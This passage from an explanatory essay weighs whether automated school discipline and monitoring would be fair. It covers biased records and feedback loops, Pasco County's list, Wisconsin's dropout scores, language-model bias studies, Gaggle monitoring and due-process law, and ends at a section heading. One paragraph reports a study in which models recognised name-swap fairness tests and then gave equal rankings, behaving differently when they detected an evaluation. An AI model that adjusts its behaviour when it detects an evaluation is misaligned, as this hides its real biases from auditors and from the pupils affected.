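Finally, the process has to stop when a reviewer cancels an alert. At Kenwood, the cancellation was sent as a separate text message, which left the original alert open on the principal's phone. The Lawyers' Committee wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and wants dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. It also proposes that nobody override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree.

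That last proposal could be dangerous if a school applied it too broadly, because reviewers will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who personally sees a pupil holding a pistol must be free to call the police at once, whatever the safety office has decided. But a principal who has only a screenshot of the cancelled alert should have to ask the reviewers first, because they have already seen everything in it.

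## Would automation make school discipline fairer?

The best argument for automation is that if software applied one rule to everybody, a child's punishment would depend less on which teacher they had. In the Californian district that Liu, Penner and Gao studied, a small group of teachers who frequently referred pupils for discipline roughly doubled the gap in referrals between Black and white pupils. A fixed penalty for fighting would also stop schools from suspending one boy and only taking a treat away from the other after the same fight.

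A district can also test software in a way it can't easily test its staff, by submitting thousands of identical cases and changing only the name. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups of names showed a reliable difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The test could have missed small biases, and it didn't involve school discipline. Still, several tests of this kind have found bias in teachers and principals.

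But consistent penalties can make discipline less fair if the reports that trigger them are biased. Administrators in California apparently discounted many complaints from the few teachers who made the most referrals, so those teachers barely widened the gap in suspensions. If software gave every referral the same number of penalty points, that discounting would end, and the same teachers would roughly double the gap in penalties, as they did the gap in referrals.

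To remove those teachers' influence, a school would have to automate the detection and reporting of misconduct, or stop counting vague complaints such as defiance. A system that detects misconduct has to learn from examples, and the obvious source is the school's own records.

### How bias in the records reaches a model

Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils from each of two neighbourhoods, Hillside and Riverside. In each group, 20% of pupils misbehave once during the term. Adults report half of the Hillside incidents and three-quarters of the Riverside ones. This difference in reporting is called differential selection. The records therefore show misconduct by 10% of Hillside pupils and 15% of Riverside pupils.

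A model that correctly fits these records will rate Riverside pupils as 1.5 times as risky. Its predictions will also match next term's records, because the same adults write those too. More records would only make the 1.5 figure more precise.

Deleting the neighbourhood from the data may not help much either. A pupil's bus route or previous school can often reveal it, and the pupil's past referrals already contain the bias.

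If the school knew how often adults reported each group's misconduct, it could easily correct the figures: 10% divided by 0.5 is 20%, and so is 15% divided by 0.75. But the school can't work out those rates from its records. To estimate them, someone would have to look for misconduct independently, for example by reviewing a random sample of corridor video. The reviewers could be biased too, but the school could at least have several people judge each clip and compare their answers. It could also train the model on events that adults rarely overlook, such as injuries that needed treatment, but the model would then have far fewer examples to learn from.

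### When adults watch whoever looks risky

The gap can grow if the school uses the model to decide whom to watch. Suppose staff split their supervision time between the two groups in proportion to the incidents recorded the previous term. Doubling the time they spend on a group doubles the share of its incidents they report, up to 100%. Given equal time with each group, they are also still more inclined to report a Riverside pupil.

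| Term | Supervision time (Hillside, Riverside) | Share of incidents reported | Recorded misconduct | Riverside's apparent relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 75% | 10%, 15% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 40%, 60% | 40%, 90% | 8%, 18% | 2.25 |
| 3 | 31%, 69% | 31%, 100% | 6.15%, 20% | 3.25 |

By the third term, Riverside pupils look more than three times as risky, even though a fifth of each group misbehaved every term. In real schools the gap would probably grow more slowly, because extra supervision uncovers less and less additional misbehaviour and some pupils behave better when an adult is nearby.

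The loop can also preserve a gap without widening it. If staff were equally ready to report both groups but started by spending 60% of their time on Riverside pupils, the records would show a ratio of 1.5. Staff would then keep spending 60% of their time on Riverside pupils, and the ratio would stay at 1.5 indefinitely.

Counting incidents per hour of supervision, instead of in total, would stop the ratio in the table from growing. It would be 1.5 in the second term instead of 2.25. But no adjustment for time can remove the original bias in reporting.

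### Why the error rates can't all be equal

A school that tries to make the model fair by requiring it to be equally accurate for both groups has to choose which measures of accuracy to equalize, because equality on some measures rules out equality on others.

Suppose that in both groups, half of the pupils the model flags have recorded misconduct, and the model misses 30% of the pupils with recorded misconduct. The false positive rate is the share of pupils without recorded misconduct whom the model flags.

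| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with recorded misconduct | 100 | 150 |
| Correct flags | 70 | 105 |
| Wrong flags | 70 | 105 |
| Pupils without recorded misconduct | 900 | 850 |
| False positive rate | 7.8% | 12.4% |

A Riverside pupil with a clean record is about 1.6 times as likely to get a flag as a Hillside pupil with a clean record. This follows from arithmetic and not from a badly built model. For a base rate b, precision p and miss rate m:

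false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p × (1 − m)

If p and m are the same for both groups but b differs, the false positive rates must differ too. The exceptions are trivial or unrealistic, such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly.

The school could equalise the false positive rates and let precision vary. For example, if it could cut Riverside's wrong flags to 66 without losing any correct ones, both rates would be 7.8%. But precision would be 61% for Riverside and 50% for Hillside, so a flag would be weaker evidence against a Hillside pupil.

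Which inequality matters most depends on what happens to a flagged child. If the child is punished, a child who did nothing wrong cares most about the chance of a false accusation, which is a good reason to equalise false positive rates. If the child gets free tutoring, a high miss rate does more harm, because children who need help don't get it.

In this example, however, the base rates differ only because adults reported the groups differently. Among the pupils with clean records, 100 from Hillside and 50 from Riverside had misbehaved. All the error rates in the table are calculated from these records rather than from what pupils actually did, so a school could equalise any of them and still treat the groups unfairly.

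### Pasco County's list of potential offenders

Pasco County, Florida, fed discipline records into a system for predicting crime. In November 2020, the Tampa Bay Times reported that the sheriff's office kept a list of 420 pupils it thought could "fall into a life of crime". The office combined the school district's data on grades, attendance and discipline with child-welfare files and its own records. It rated pupils in 16 categories as on track, at risk, off track or critical. A single D grade or witnessing violence at home was enough for an "at risk" rating. The office did not tell the children or their parents.

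The sheriff's office replied that only one analyst and the school resource officers could see the list, and that officers used it to offer mentoring and resources, such as fishing trips. It also said the list was meant to identify children facing other risks, such as self-harm or becoming victims of crime. But its 82-page manual described the aim in five places as finding likely future criminals and didn't mention those other risks. The manual also encouraged officers to use their relationships with pupils to look for "the seeds of criminal activity".

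The discipline records were a poor guide to who would commit crimes. Schools in the county were twice as likely to suspend Black pupils and disabled pupils or refer them to the police. After an investigation covering 2018–19 to 2021–22, the Justice Department concluded that the district had discriminated against disabled pupils by routinely suspending them or calling the police over disability-related behaviour that staff could have handled with support and de-escalation (WUSF, 2024). To the extent that the sheriff's ratings counted those suspensions, the sheriff was treating some children's disabilities as signs of future crime.

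Bacardi Jackson, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the newspaper that the list could have a "circular effect", in which officers would pay more attention to the listed pupils, who would then face more discipline. Jackson was predicting the same loop as in the Riverside example. The sheriff's office refused to release the list, so it is very hard for anyone else to check what happened to the children on it.

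A separate programme in the same county gives some evidence that closer watching finds more offences. The sheriff's office used a computer formula to list "prolific offenders", many of them under 18. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account by the legal group that represented some of those listed, reports that deputies visited their homes and looked for reasons to cite the families, such as long grass or missing house numbers. Deputies presumably did not visit neighbours with equally long grass. In December 2024 the sheriff admitted that the home checks had violated the Constitution and agreed never to resume them.

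That settlement didn't cover the school list. The district had revised its data-sharing agreement with the sheriff by May 2021, but a coalition of opponents complained that the programme had been "amended, not ended", according to a Southern Poverty Law Center timeline. The agreement therefore ended either more slowly or less completely than Ray and Boitey's account suggests.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

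Wisconsin used risk scores to direct help, and its system is much better documented. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, as a score from 0 to 100. The data included test scores, attendance and days of suspension. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, each pupil also received a separate discipline rating. The rating was "high" risk after three or more days of suspension or expulsion in a year and "moderate" after one or two. A principal who chose a three-day suspension over a two-day one therefore changed the rating that the child's teachers saw the next year.

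In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk did, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labelled high-risk. The system ranked pupils fairly well, but a teacher who assumed that a "high-risk" pupil would not graduate on time would usually have been wrong. Kennise Perry, who had attended Milwaukee's public schools, objected to the label itself. "You're not even giving them a chance," she told The Markup (2023).

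The scores also differed by race. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating on time was 80%, white pupils scored around 35 and other pupils scored closer to 60. Both scores were too low, but the error was larger for white pupils. A school that offered help to the lowest scorers first would have put white pupils ahead of equally at-risk pupils of other races.

If the school had used the same ranking to decide whom to watch or punish, the white pupils would have fared worse. Which group a biased score harms therefore depends on what adults do with it.

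Wisconsin also shows how severe the trade-off between error rates can be. In 2019–20, over 94% of white pupils and 75% of Black pupils graduated on time. With base rates that far apart, a score with equal precision and equal miss rates would have a false positive rate more than five times as high for Black pupils. (This is a calculation from the formula above, not a measurement of the state's system.)

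It is unclear whether the warnings helped anyone. Pupils just above and just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk were nearly alike, so Perdomo and colleagues compared their graduation rates to estimate the effect of the label. The high-risk label seemed to raise on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. One likely reason for the weak result is that the label has no effect unless a school acts on it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set instructions for responding to the label and did not systematically record what they did.

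The evidence on discipline is more discouraging. Perdomo and colleagues cite a federal trial that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to use an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no change in the number of pupils they suspended.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have targeted its help just as well without scoring individual children, because a pupil's school and district already predict most of the risk. Five schools produced 10% of the state's dropouts, so the state could send counsellors there without labelling any child high-risk. The researchers caution that this may not work where patterns of segregation differ. Misconduct may also be less concentrated in a few schools than dropping out is.

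Wisconsin withdrew the scores in October 2023. The state's Department of Public Instruction said in a letter to districts that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and pupils.

### Suspension or detention?

A language model can pick up stereotypes without seeing a school's records, because it learns from vast amounts of human writing. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tests for one such stereotype, the perception of Black girls as more mature and more to blame than white girls of the same age.

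The researchers asked models to invent profiles of two girls who were "both acting out", such as Erin and Latasha, and to assign them a suspension or a detention. In a second task, the model had to decide which girl had committed a minor crime and which had been wrongly accused of it. The bias score is the share of Black girls who got the worse outcome minus the share of white girls who did. A score of 0 means equal treatment, and 1 means that only Black girls got the worse outcome.

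| Model | Suspension or detention | Guilty or wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.04 | −0.05 |

If the model suspended exactly one girl in each pair, a score of 0.16 means it chose the Black girl 58% of the time. Only the two highest suspension scores met the study's strict significance threshold (p < 0.01). None of the models treated Asian girls significantly differently from white girls on this task.

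The scores for guilt were all statistically indistinguishable from zero. Castleman and Korolova suspect that developers have worked harder to remove bias from criminal cases. A school that tested a model only on questions of guilt could have missed its bias in choosing penalties.

An important weakness of the experiment as a test of punishment is that the models made up the girls' behaviour. In one example, Llama wrote that Erin talked back to teachers, while Latasha had a physical fight that damaged property. A suspension for Latasha is then a harsher penalty for a more serious offence, and the bias lies in what the model made up about her. That bias would be dangerous if a teacher asked a model to expand a brief note into an incident report, but it doesn't show that the model would punish two girls differently for the same act.

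The study also left out boys, and newer models have since replaced all four that it tested. Larger models showed more bias than smaller ones from the same company, so there was no reason to expect that size alone would remove the bias.

### The same pupil with a different name

Researchers at Common Sense Media asked two AI products, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini, for a behaviour plan for a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names that suggested a white pupil and 50 times with names that suggested a Black pupil. The plans for pupils with Black-sounding names were more punitive overall, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*.

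Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression for Annie and "immediate" responses for Lakeesha. Kareem's plan didn't mention positive reinforcement. These differences suggest bias, but someone has to judge whether an immediate response is harsher than a non-escalating one, and a teacher could reasonably want both.

Google and MagicSchool both said they could not replicate the findings, though Google switched off the shortcut that generated these plans while it did more testing. Both companies have an interest in disputing the findings. But language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, and companies update them often, so both sides may have reported their results honestly. Google has since released newer models than those in the 2025 test, so the findings may not apply to its current products.

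Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Prothero (2025) in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* that the plans for Black-sounding names looked "pretty good" when he read them one at a time. He saw the pattern only when he compared the two full samples, so a teacher who checks each plan before using it would probably not notice the bias. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use AI to write behaviour plans, and to apply extra scrutiny if they do. That scrutiny would have to include comparing plans across many pupils.

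MagicSchool tells users to leave out pupils' names, and the Wisconsin staff who consult Gemini about behaviour already do so. Leaving them out should help, but it doesn't remove every clue to a pupil's race.

### Newer models and other clues

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) compared names with dialect as a source of bias. He asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about short texts. Changing a white-sounding name to a Black-sounding one made the models 1.2 percentage points more likely, on average, to call the person aggressive. The difference was significant for only one model.

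Dialect had a much larger effect. Törnberg wrote 20 pairs of messages with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. All 19 models were more likely to detect anger in the African American English version, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 were more likely to label it toxic. The messages weren't written by pupils, and many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now out of date. The result is still worrying for software that scans pupils' chats, because a child's dialect is much harder to remove from a message than a name.

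The models also rated people with Black-sounding names as more employable. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected for hiring bias, which many people test for, and left less visible stereotypes in place.

Other studies have found biases in both directions. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, asked six models to act as school counsellors and collected 243,000 answers on four-point scales. They varied only the pupil's label, such as "low-income" or "African American female", and compared each answer with the one for an unlabelled pupil. When given no other information about the pupil, the models rated low-income pupils' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower. But they gave African American girls college recommendations that were 0.37 points more ambitious.

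When a description was vague and negative, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", the models rated nearly every labelled group more favourably than the unlabelled student. The study included a question about how severely to discipline a pupil, but its text does not report the answers by group, so it provides only indirect evidence about punishment.

More favourable treatment isn't always good for a child. The Hechinger Report describes a Stanford experiment in which models gave more praise to essays attributed to Black pupils, and more advice on argument and evidence for essays attributed to white pupils. A model that was more lenient about a Black boy's shoving could similarly leave him with less help to stop.

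More detailed descriptions reduced the bias, which is the most useful finding for schools. The average difference between labelled and unlabelled pupils was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. If the same holds for discipline, a model would be less biased in responding to "threw a chair at the wall" than to "was disruptive". One of the six models, DeepSeek Reasoner, stayed just as biased when it had the facts, while GPT-5.2 showed very little bias at any level of detail. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, and the newer models may not behave the same way. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on student selection in which even the direction of bias changed between versions of a model.

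A school would therefore need to repeat its tests whenever a vendor changes the model, and the tests can mislead. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications with different names, then asked what the request was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked all the applicants equally. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models identified it only 2% of the time. Being first in the list also helped an application about as much as any group's names did.

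A school could apply the same method by mixing its test cases with ordinary incidents in random order. It could also give the test cases to its deputy heads to compare them with the software, because software with some bias might still be fairer than the people who now make the decisions.

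## Would an accurate system be acceptable?

Suppose a school ran all of those tests and its software passed. It never mistakes wrestling for a fight, never misses a shove, and makes no more errors about one group of pupils than another. No such system exists, but imagining one separates the problems that better engineering could solve from those it couldn't. At least four objections would remain, concerning who may blame a child, how closely adults should watch children, why children behave well, and whether a child can argue with a machine.

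### Who is entitled to blame a child?

The philosopher Antony Duff argues that punishment should communicate blame. On this view, a fine differs from a tax because it is a way of telling people that they did wrong and asking them to accept that and make amends. Duff writes mainly about criminal law, but the idea applies at least as well to schools, because part of a school's job is to teach children why an act is wrong.

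A boy who is punished for shoving another boy in the corridor should understand from the punishment that he wronged him. Only someone entitled to blame him can convey this, such as a teacher who is responsible for both boys and will listen to his side. Software isn't entitled to blame him, so an automatic detention takes away his lunchtime without anyone blaming him. A long discussion with a chatbot about the shove wouldn't change this, because the chatbot wouldn't be responsible for either boy.

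Defenders of automation can reply that most school discipline is too minor to need a face-toface conversation, as when a pupil pays a small fine for returning a library book late. They can add that the head teacher who approved the penalty is a person with authority, and that the software delivers her message much as a printed letter would.

That reply works for lateness and for other rules that mainly keep a building running, though less well for the shove. The head can announce in August that shoving is wrong, but she can't blame this boy then for what he does in March. Someone has to look at what he did and decide that he deserves blame. A human signature isn't enough, because a teacher can hand out detentions without considering what each child did. The school also has less right to blame the boy if staff ignored his complaints about bullying before he finally pushed back.

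### Room to make mistakes

Children learn self-control partly by failing at it. Critics of constant monitoring can argue that adults should therefore miss some of a child's mistakes and forgive others. A system that notices everything and keeps a permanent record prevents both, and greater accuracy makes the problem worse.

Suppose a pupil breaks a minor rule once every school day, each recorded breach adds one penalty point to his record, and 15 points bring a suspension. If teachers notice a tenth of the breaches, he reaches 15 points after 150 school days, near the end of the year. If software notices them all, he reaches 15 points in three weeks, so the school's discipline has become ten times as harsh even though its rules are the same.

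The school could easily fix the arithmetic by raising the threshold to 150 points, or by deleting each point after a week so that he never has more than five. An expiry date can even be more dependable than a teacher's forgiveness, because a teacher may forgive a charming boy more readily than a sullen one.

Lighter penalties and expiring records answer most of this objection, but not all of it. When a teacher forgives a child, she knows what he did and decides to trust him again. Deleting his record doesn't show him that anyone trusts him. A pupil who is always watched also never gets the chance to behave well when nobody is looking, which is presumably what the school wants him to learn.

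### Good behaviour for points

A boy may stop shoving people because it hurts them, or because he loses 10 points for it. Only the first reason still applies when he isn't being scored. If constant rewards and penalties weaken a child's own reasons for behaving well, a school that automates discipline could improve conduct in its corridors but worsen it everywhere else.

Psychologists have argued for more than 50 years about whether rewards reduce intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes two early experiments. One studied nursery-school children who had shown a strong interest in a new drawing activity. Some of them received rewards, and after the rewards stopped, they drew less than the children who had never received any.

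In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded from a meta-analysis that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall, and wrote that teachers had "no reason to resist" incentive systems. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) and reached the opposite conclusion. Their main measure was how much people kept doing an activity by choice after the rewards ended. Rewards for taking part reduced it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. If persistence follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means about two-thirds of unrewarded people carried on for longer than the average person rewarded for taking part.

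People's self-reported interest in the activity fell less, by 0.15 for taking part and 0.17 for finishing. Positive feedback, such as telling people they had done well, increased persistence.

In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci, Koestner and Ryan explain why the two reviews disagree. They say that Cameron and Pierce mixed boring tasks with interesting ones, counted some behaviour while the rewards were still on offer, and chose some unsuitable comparison groups. Cameron and Pierce had also discarded about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with about 4% in the later review. Cameron and Pierce were not persuaded, and with Katherine Banko they published *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*, which repeats their finding that the negative effects were limited and easy to prevent in practice. The argument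 has continued, and *The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance* lists studies and reviews on both sides.

The complaints about method seem sound to the extent that we can't tell from behaviour during a reward what happens after it ends. But they have limited bearing on school conduct, because the 1999 review deliberately included only tasks that people found at least moderately interesting. Few children enjoy lining up quietly, so most have no enjoyment of it to lose. Points for punctuality may therefore do little harm. Points for kindness seem riskier, because many children like helping a friend and might come to see it as a way to earn something.

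Nearly all the studies used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing. They tested rewards, so they provide little evidence about how years of deductions affect a child. The Good Behavior Game is closer to classroom life, and its long-term results don't suggest that its rewards ruined children's motives.

How adults give a reward also seems to matter. Deci and colleagues distinguish rewards that tell people they are good at something from those that feel like an attempt to control them. They cite an experiment in which the same kind of reward did more damage when the experimenter gave it in a controlling way. A teacher who says "you waited for Sam, and he noticed" is telling the child what they did well. A phone alert about lost points probably feels more like control, though nobody has to use conduct software that way. Overall, this evidence is a reason for caution about running tallies, but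 it is much too weak to justify banning them.

### Arguing with a machine

Even an accurate record can leave out why a child acted, so someone needs to challenge it. Complaints are also one way a school can learn that an accurate system has become inaccurate after an update, but children who believe machines too readily may never complain.

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested whether children go along with robots that are plainly wrong. They adapted psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which a participant says which of three lines is the same length as another line, after everyone else in the group has answered aloud. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all deliberately give the same wrong answer.

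The researchers tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school in the Plymouth area of England. They randomly assigned 21 to do the task alone and 22 to do it with three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall. When the robots gave wrong answers, the children with them made significantly more mistakes than the children working alone. In the other six rounds they did no worse, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. In the rounds with wrong answers, 74% of the children's mistakes matched what the robots had said. Since each round had two wrong lines, random mistakes would have matched about half the time. In a parallel experiment with 60 adults, human companions swayed the participants, but robots did not.

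No children heard the wrong answers from other children, so the experiment can't show whether robots have more influence than classmates. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may also have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots. Whether children defer to the machine or to the adult behind it hardly matters for discipline, because the school's software has the school's authority.

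Teenagers also defer to robots, at least over schoolwork. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 Swedish high-school students discuss eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits with a robot that argued for the wrong answer on two of them. The students sided with the robot 94% of the time when it sounded certain and 71% when it sounded unsure. The robot was right on the questions used for both figures, so agreeing with it was often sensible. But students who had used language models more were easier to influence, especially on the two questions where the robot was wrong.

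The same researchers ran a harder test in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (2026). All 22 secondary pupils produced evidence for the right solution to a geometry problem, while the robot argued for a wrong one. Three pupils accepted the robot's solution immediately, eleven accepted it after a debate, and eight did not accept it. Neither study had a human argue for the same wrong answers, and a confident teacher might have persuaded just as many.

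Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play a word-guessing game with a robot or a woman on video. This partner gave four right answers and then four wrong ones. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children or the adults did, and grew more sceptical after mistakes. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) found that three- to five-year-olds trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult, but the younger ones trusted an inaccurate robot less than an inaccurate adult. The evidence on older participants is also mixed. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) notes that people conformed to groups of robots in some studies but not in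 others.

The results may conflict because the children received different feedback. Players in Flanagan's game learned after every round whether their partner had been right, while nobody corrected the robot in the line test or the geometry problem. Children seem able to distrust a machine once they have seen it fail, but less able to resist one that sounds confident when no one else objects. An official alert on a school's letterhead is close to the second situation.

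None of these experiments involved accusing a child of anything, and a boy wrongly accused of shoving someone has a strong reason to deny it. He may also find it easier to tell his teacher that the computer is wrong than to tell her that she is wrong. In Asch's research, people conformed far less when even one other person disagreed with the majority. A teacher who openly doubts an alert might similarly make it easier for a child to dispute it.

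A pupil's agreement is weak evidence that the system was right. In the classroom study *Who will you imitate?*, children said they had copied a robot's odd movements more than the video showed, possibly because they thought the researchers wanted that answer. A child who clicks "I accept" on a behaviour report may also be giving the answer they think is wanted.

### "Will this get Gaggled?"

Children can also say less when a system monitors them. At Lawrence High School in Kansas, which uses monitoring software called Gaggle, pupils ask each other "Will this get Gaggled?" as they write, The Washington Post reports. Natasha Torkzaban, a former editor of the school newspaper, edited a friend's college essay while logged into her school account. She says Gaggle flagged it because it contained the words "mental health". When another editor, Suzana Kennedy, asked the school for records of what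 Gaggle had flagged, Gaggle blocked the school's reply.

The newspaper's editors complained in 2024 that the software could expose their confidential sources to school officials, and administrators agreed to exempt them. Jennifer Jones, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, called the campaign a success, but the pupils now allege that the district never honoured the exemption (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

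Nine current and former pupils sued the district in August 2025, claiming that the monitoring violated their privacy and their freedom of the press. The district denies violating the First Amendment and argues that the flagged material was not protected speech (Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*). Later that month, a court motion accused officials of censoring student journalists and intimidating their adviser, which the district also denied (Student Press Law Center's *Lawrence HS censors student journalists after they sue district* (2025)). A federal judge refused to issue an emergency order, partly because a ban on publication had already ended.

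The pupils have won one part of the case. In summer 2026 the judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees because it had broken the state's open-records law. The pupils had waited months for documents they requested about the district's unannounced change of monitoring software. No court has yet decided whether the monitoring itself was lawful. A jury trial on the wider lawsuit should begin in January 2027.

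These accounts, mostly from people suing the district, show that some pupils felt inhibited, but not how many others changed what they wrote. The fear is reasonable, though, because schools often use monitoring to discipline pupils as well as to help them. Jones also cites a Center for Democracy & Technology report that found monitoring had revealed private details of pupils' sexuality against their wishes.

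Greater accuracy would reassure a pupil who jokes about dying in a fitness test, but not one who is depressed and doesn't want the school to know, because an accurate system would flag her.

Monitoring can still help more children even if it makes some pupils stop writing about suicidal thoughts. Suppose 100 pupils a year would write to a friend about such thoughts, and adults would learn of 30 of them without monitoring. A school then installs software that catches 80% of these messages. If 40 pupils stop writing and tell nobody, the software still finds 48 of the remaining 60, so adults help more children than before. If 70 stop, it finds only 24. By this measure, the software does more harm than good once more than about 62 pupils stop writing. Nobody knows the real numbers, and counting alerts can't reveal them because the count leaves out messages that pupils decided not to write.

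Using the alerts for punishment as well would give pupils another reason to keep quiet, without finding any more children in danger. Secrecy probably adds to the problem. A Texas district refused to tell the Knight Institute which keywords it monitors, saying that publishing them would threaten its network's security. Lightspeed, a monitoring company, says its AI looks for distress and potential harm, "not things like bad words or flirting". A pupil who can't check what their own school monitors may avoid writing about any of these things.

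### What an accurate system could do well

An accurate system would also have benefits, which pupils who dislike their teachers might notice first. A teenager who believes that Mr Harris picks on him may see every detention as further proof. If software records lateness for everyone, he has less reason to think so, and Mr Harris can spend the conversation on why he keeps missing the bus. Young children may also take a machine's mistakes less personally. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a human and a robot naming objects. The children tended to think that an unreliable human was making mistakes on purpose, but not an unreliable robot. Naming objects is very different from accusing a teenager, who may decide that the school has stopped caring about him.

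Predictable rules matter most to children who are bad at reading adults. A pupil who can't tell when a teacher's patience is about to run out may do much better with a fixed limit and a warning just before they reach it. The software could give the warning and let the teacher decide what to do if the pupil goes past the limit, so this benefit doesn't depend on automatic punishment.

Bullied pupils have the strongest case for accurate detection. A bully can spread incidents over a week, so one teacher may see a shove on Monday and another may hear a laugh on Wednesday, and neither thinks it worth reporting. An accurate system could connect these incidents, and the victim wouldn't have to report anyone and risk revenge. A child whom adults have repeatedly disbelieved might welcome a camera even if the rest of the school resents it.

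The argument for leaving children's mistakes unseen is less convincing when the mistake hurts another child, because a shove that no adult notices still hurts the boy who was shoved. It is much more convincing for running in the corridor, swearing in a private message or daydreaming, where hardly anyone suffers if adults miss it. A school could watch only for acts that hurt someone. It would then stop recording most of what conduct software now counts, and a teacher would still have to talk to the bully.

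## What does the law already require?

Legislators wrote few laws specifically for disciplinary software, but several older laws apply to it. Most bind the school rather than the company that sells the software. In the United States, the strongest protections apply only to suspension and more severe punishments.

| Law | Whom it binds | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| *Goss v. Lopez* | US public schools | 1975 |
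| Disability review | US public schools, including charter schools | 1997 |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | US schools that receive federal money | 1964 |
| Education and Inspections Act, section 91 | State schools in England | 2007 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that process personal data in the EU | 2018 |
| EU AI Act | Companies that sell AI in the EU, and schools that use it | In stages from 2025 |
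| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Countries that have ratified it | 1990 |

### Notice and a chance to reply

In 1971 a school in Columbus, Ohio, suspended Dwight Lopez after a disturbance in the lunchroom. Lopez testified that the school had suspended at least 75 other pupils that day and that he had only been a bystander. Nobody gave him a hearing, and Ohio law didn't require one for suspensions of up to ten days. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that suspending pupils without a hearing violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

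Before a suspension of ten days or less, a public school must tell the pupil what they are accused of. If the pupil denies it, the school must explain its evidence and listen to the pupil's side. This can be a short conversation within minutes of the incident. If the pupil is a continuing danger or is disrupting lessons, the school can remove them first and talk soon afterwards. The pupil has no general right to a lawyer or to question witnesses, though longer suspensions and expulsions may require more formal procedures.

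A school would therefore break the law if its software suspended a boy for reaching 15 conduct points and nobody spoke to him before he was sent home. But *Goss* doesn't cover private schools or most lesser penalties. In *Laney v. Farley* (2007), a federal appeals court found that a Tennessee school didn't have to give a girl notice and a hearing before a one-day in-school suspension. An automatic detention is very unlikely to require either.

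The Supreme Court has not decided whether a school can meet this duty if the vendor keeps its method secret. The method hardly matters if the evidence is a video of a fight, because the school can show the pupil the clip. It matters much more if the only evidence is a score, such as a 90% chance that a chatbot wrote an essay. The pupil can deny using a chatbot, but can't explain why the score is wrong.

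Courts treated secret scores differently in two cases about adults. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check the secret performance scores that could get them fired. The district later settled. But in *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a secret risk score when sentencing, as long as it wasn't the deciding factor.

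*Goss* requires so little that "the detector flagged your essay" might be enough explanation for a three-day suspension. An expelled pupil would have a better argument that this explanation is inadequate, especially if the school had no other evidence.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, a federal law from 1974, also lets parents see their child's school records and ask for corrections. Parents should usually be able to see a flag the school has kept, but probably not how the vendor's model works.

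### When a disability causes the behaviour

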